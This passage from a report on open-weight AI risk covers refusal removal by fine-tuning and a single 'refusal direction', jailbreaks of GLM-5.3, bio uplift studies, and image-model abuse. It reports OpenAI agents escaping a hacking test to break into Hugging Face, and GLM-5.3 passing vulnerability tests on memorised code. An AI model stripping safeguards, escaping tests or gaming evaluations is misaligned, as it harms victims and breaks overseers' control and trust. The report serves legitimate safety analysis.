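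Qi and colleagues also found that training on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, though to a lesser extent. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its records could therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident. The researchers told OpenAI what they had found before publishing, which at least gave it a chance to respond.

These experiments measured whether a model would answer, not whether its answers would help a criminal. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals and tested general knowledge, and they thought the models of the time had limited potential for misuse. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, cites evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens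 as models get larger. It recommends that developers treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

### Making safeguards last

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards keep working. Tamirisa and colleagues, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), reported that safeguards trained this way withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a single update of the weights.

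In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), another group led by Qi later found that small changes to the test set-up could defeat such defences, including Tamirisa's. Tse and colleagues report that methods for making a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge tend to hide it rather than remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive. That would still be useful, because a safeguard that cost a million dollars to remove would stop most criminals, though perhaps not most governments.

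A more promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats, and they did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering gave ten times as much protection as defences added after training. It used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

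Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. It also has to happen before training, so it can't help with models that people have already downloaded. The result also might not hold for the largest models. Inkling is about 140 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Thinking Machines Lab thinks a capable model might work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning.

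The results of filtering also vary by subject. Casper and colleagues found that it works better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so filtering it out would also make an open model much less useful to defenders. The same could happen to some extent in biology, where a model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses may be less useful to people developing vaccines.

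Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, assuming that attackers would remove the safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the altered model still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level of capability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. The altered gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

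This is a better test than checking whether the released version refuses, because it estimates what an attacker could get out of the weights. But o3 is a questionable baseline for marginal risk. People could use o3 only through OpenAI, with its refusals and monitoring, so a somewhat weaker model without restrictions could still help someone whose request o3 would have refused. The test also reflects the fine-tuning methods and tools of 2025, and attackers can keep the weights and try again when better methods and tools are available.

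OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data, apparently with little effect. It is hard to say why filtering failed there and worked in *Deep Ignorance*, because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, from choosing training data to tracing altered copies of a model after release. They want developers to publish their methods and test results as well as the weights.

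### Help with biological weapons

A model can score well on a biology test without being much help to someone planning an attack. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than without it.

The debate about open weights has drawn on four studies in particular. Gopal and colleagues organised a hackathon for *Will Releasing the Weights of Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* (2023). Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran a planning exercise at the research organisation RAND for *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). OpenAI tested GPT-4 for *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026).

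| Study | Models | Participants and task | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | Llama 2 70B (open), with and without refusals | One small group, asking how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus | None | Without refusals, the model gave some participants nearly all the key information |
| RAND | Two unnamed language models | 12 small teams, planning an attack | Teams with only the internet | Experts rated the plans of both groups as about equally workable |
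| OpenAI | GPT-4 (closed) | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, answering questions about creating a biological threat | Half the participants, with only the internet | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither statistically significant |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading commercial models of mid-2025 | 153 novices, doing laboratory tasks | 76 people, with only the internet | 4 of 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, against 5 of 76 without |

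The hackathon is the only one of the four designed to test an open model, and it had no control group. It showed that Llama 2 gave out much more information once its refusals were removed, but not that the participants learned anything they couldn't have found online. Kapoor and colleagues noted that such information was already public.

RAND and OpenAI fixed this flaw by giving some participants only internet access. OpenAI also gave its biologists a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, which makes the result more relevant to open models. Neither study found a significant benefit. In July 2024, NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than the internet did. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and the participants only had to write plans or answer questions. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that information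 was the main obstacle to an attack in any case.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is stronger evidence because people had to do the work by hand. Only 9 of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, which supports Yann LeCun's view that building a biological weapon is very hard even with good instructions. But with so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without it.

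Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances. The trial tested only novices, and a trained biologist who lacked one or two skills might have gained either more or less.

Open models follow closed ones closely enough that people could probably download models about as capable as those in the trial by the middle of 2026. The result is mildly reassuring about those models, but we can infer little from it about the stronger ones released since.

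None of the four studies measured what open weights add. To do that, researchers would have to give one group a current open model with its refusals removed, another a closed model with its usual safeguards, and a third only the internet.

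## What has happened after models were released

Developers published weights without waiting for such an experiment, so by late 2026 there was a record of what people had done with them.

### Research on released models

The clearest benefit has been to research on models' internals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues recorded the internal activity of 13 open chat models while the models read harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a single pattern of activity that controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The discovery showed developers how shallow their refusal training was, but it also gave everyone else an easy way to undo it.

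An ordinary API, which returns only text, would not have been enough for this work. Structured access could have been enough, but only if a developer had let outsiders read and change a model's internal activity.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to OpenAI's best early that year, wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. About 19% of its programs had serious flaws when the request mentioned no such subject, compared with 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial site in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, so it knew the fault was in the model and not in a filter DeepSeek had placed around it. If it had tested R1 only through DeepSeek's own service, it could have found the pattern but not determined whether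 the model or a filter caused it.

Other tests of R1 did not require its weights. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) cites R1's results on OCCULT, a set of tests from the American research organisation MITRE, as evidence that open models can help attackers. R1 correctly answered more than 90% of OCCULT's hardest multiple-choice questions on hacking, but anyone with an API account could have asked it the same questions.

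Outsiders have also made important discoveries about closed models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code, and found that the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They saw the effect in an open model too, and other researchers then used open models to look for its internal cause. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its safety research needs weights, and that experiments on open models are easier for other researchers to repeat because a provider can't change or withdraw the model.

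### Image models

The worst documented harm from open weights is sexual imagery of children. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The model's safety filter was a separate piece of code that users could delete.

In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child-protection charity, estimated that realistic AI images made up less than 1% of the child sexual abuse files in the communities they studied, but that the share was growing. That autumn the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, counted 20,254 AI images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be illegal under UK law.

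An image rarely carries reliable proof of which program made it, so the evidence that offenders relied on open tools comes mainly from their own conversations. They named Stable Diffusion, exchanged instructions and shared versions fine-tuned on pictures of real victims. These conversations are good evidence of which tools offenders preferred, but they don't establish the exact share of images each tool produced. The preference is easy to explain, since open tools can run on a private computer, where nobody else can see what a person generates.

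The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. In July 2025 it said that the makers of such videos appeared to have fine-tuned freely available models on abuse material.

Public inspection uncovered one cause. LAION-5B, the collection of web images behind the early versions of Stable Diffusion, was public, and in December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to more than 3,200 suspected abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the collection and later published a cleaned version. Outsiders could not have run this check on a closed developer's training data. But Thiel's report came 16 months after Stable Diffusion's release, and cleaning the data did not change the models people already had. Stability AI had removed most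 sexual images from the training data for version 2.0, but many users stayed with version 1.5. When the company Runway took down its official copy of 1.5 in August 2024, other copies remained online.

Closed models have also caused serious harm. For several days around New Year 2026, users of X used Grok, the closed model built into X, to edit photographs so that people appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Not all of these would be illegal, so the figure isn't comparable with the IWF's counts. Grok's owner, xAI, restricted the feature after governments protested. A closed model's safety therefore depends on its owner's willingness to restrict it, though nobody could have restricted Stable Diffusion in the same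 way once its weights were released.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

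The company's automated monitoring, which uses language models, detected the intrusion. Investigators then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the log to leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

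When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it did not know which model was responsible. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the attackers turned out to be OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. If nobody had published model weights, the attack would still have happened, and the investigation would have been slower.

The incident supports defensive parity, but people have made too much of it. The Center for European Policy Analysis wrote that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, "succeeded in defusing the danger" and that AI defence matches AI offence when safeguards don't get in the way. But Hugging Face says the model analysed the attack after other systems had detected it. The victim was also an AI company with the staff and computers to run a model of about 750 billion weights at short notice, which few hospitals or town councils could do.

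GLM-5.2 was useful to the investigators because it did not refuse their requests, and it would be useful to an intruder for the same reason. The non-profit SaferAI gave the model hacking tasks and potentially dangerous biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other organisations to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an attack.

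Another remedy would be for closed developers to vet security teams in advance. If one had approved Hugging Face's team beforehand, its safeguards could have allowed the team to submit the log. Companies already keep incident-response firms on retainer, and they could arrange access to a model in the same way. The victim would still have to send its secrets to a supplier, which in this case might have been OpenAI.

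### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave access only to selected security partners in the meantime. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but it writes in the model's Hugging Face documentation, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability "developed faster than we expected". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models of this kind would probably speed up attacks.

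Z.ai also presented the model as a tool for defenders. It said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). These are the developer's own figures, and finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with GLM-5.3, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes.

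Three outside groups then tested the model. On 17 September the first, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called it the most capable open-weight model so far in cybersecurity.

Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to the summary in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

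Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the method, while the same methods failed on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells Claude, so it gains from that comparison. Blanco also points out that the simulation ran no code, so it measured whether the model would cooperate, not whether an attack would work. But the finding is easy to believe, because several developers published copies of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed within days of the release.

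The third group was Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. It tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each of which required a long series of dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 had completed none two months earlier. Three out of 13 was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

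Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the high scores. It asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, and in about 80% of the successful runs examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training. The model still reproduced memorised code when told not to. Supporters of release hope for safety findings like this, which could help organisations decide how far to trust the model. But Irregular had already seen closed models rely on memorised code, so it hadn't needed weights to discover the problem.

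The three groups agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance on earlier open models. It overturned a reassuring result from only weeks earlier. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never ran arbitrary code on the target. CAISI reported at the time that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from trying.

### The lag behind closed models

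Testers measure how much time defenders have to prepare by counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it.

| Source | Open models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Released from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
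| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Blanco | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Barry works at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3 is longer than CAISI's, but differences of this size are normal. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has more of them. The simulated networks lacked active defenders, so neither figure shows how a model would do against a well-protected company.

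The lag also grows and shrinks as each side releases models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead of DeepSeek in 2025, and how an update to R1 then brought DeepSeek close again.

Some defenders have used the lag well. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. Structured access worked here as its supporters intended, giving defenders a head start they would not have had if Anthropic had published the weights in April.

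After finding a flaw, defenders still have to fix it and get the fix to users. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Attackers have always been able to learn about flaws from published fixes, but a cheap model leaves defenders much less time to deliver those fixes. Delivery can take longer for the many products that, unlike Firefox, don't update themselves.

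### Attacks since the release

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert argued that the predicted disaster had not happened. Lambert is an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects and supports open models. He saw little public evidence that much had changed, and Blanco, summarizing the post, adds that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up an existing trend.

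Within weeks, there was a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people began calling "Black October", and a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive, forced change he expected in how companies maintain software, though he thought it still suited people who had already expected AI to bring difficulties. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe.

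Black October is hard to interpret because defenders who scan their code with better models also produce a rush of disclosures, and many of those flaws will have been fixed before anyone exploited them. Lambert took reports of overstretched emergency security teams as a sign of "the system working". That may be right for large technology companies, but it doesn't necessarily apply to organisations that are slow to install fixes.

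Little is known about which models attackers use. Lambert says most of the models in publicly known cases were closed. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. But this record is bound to undercount attacks that use open models, because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing, while nobody can see what people do with a downloaded copy. Even with more than 17,000 logged events, Hugging Face could not tell what kind of model was used to attack it.

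Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects serious attackers to avoid closed models because the developers would catch them. If so, the public cases mainly involve careless attackers. Saxe still wants American companies to release more open models, arguing that abandoning that market would be very risky.

The absence of attacks traced to GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence that the model caused no harm. It is stronger evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, because people would have noticed widespread failures of public infrastructure whichever model was responsible. But those forecasts have had only a few months to come true, and attackers can keep improving the tools they build around the same weights.

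### What one country can do

The timeline of important open models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four releases from 2026: GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All four came from China, so an American ban on publishing weights would not have stopped them.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to hold back Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, by putting it on the Entity List, which bars American firms from selling it technology without a licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 nineteen months later. The restriction may have slowed the company, but Z.ai still came within months of the best American models.

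The US government could still forbid American sites from hosting Chinese models and American companies from using them. That would make the models less convenient to get and might deter casual misuse. But the Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made by other people, and no order could recall those copies. Businesses that obey the law would lose the models first, including companies in the position Hugging Face was in that July. A columnist at Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to strengthen their computer systems instead.

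This argument, like Krikorian's similar one, is less convincing for models that nobody has released yet. If an American company were about to publish a model much more capable than any Chinese open model, an American rule could give defenders several months, and Project Glasswing shows what they can do with that time.

US policy has so far favoured release. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, encourages open-weight models, partly to keep the world from depending on Chinese ones, and directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. But an unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months, according to another Lawfare column.

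China's government also promotes open models. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for support for open-source communities. A month later, the government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* warned that open models can spread their flaws to the products built on them and make it easier for criminals to build malicious systems. None of these American and Chinese documents sets a level of ability above which a developer must keep its weights private. Z.ai itself judged GLM-5.3 dangerous enough to delay and chose the two-week length of the delay.
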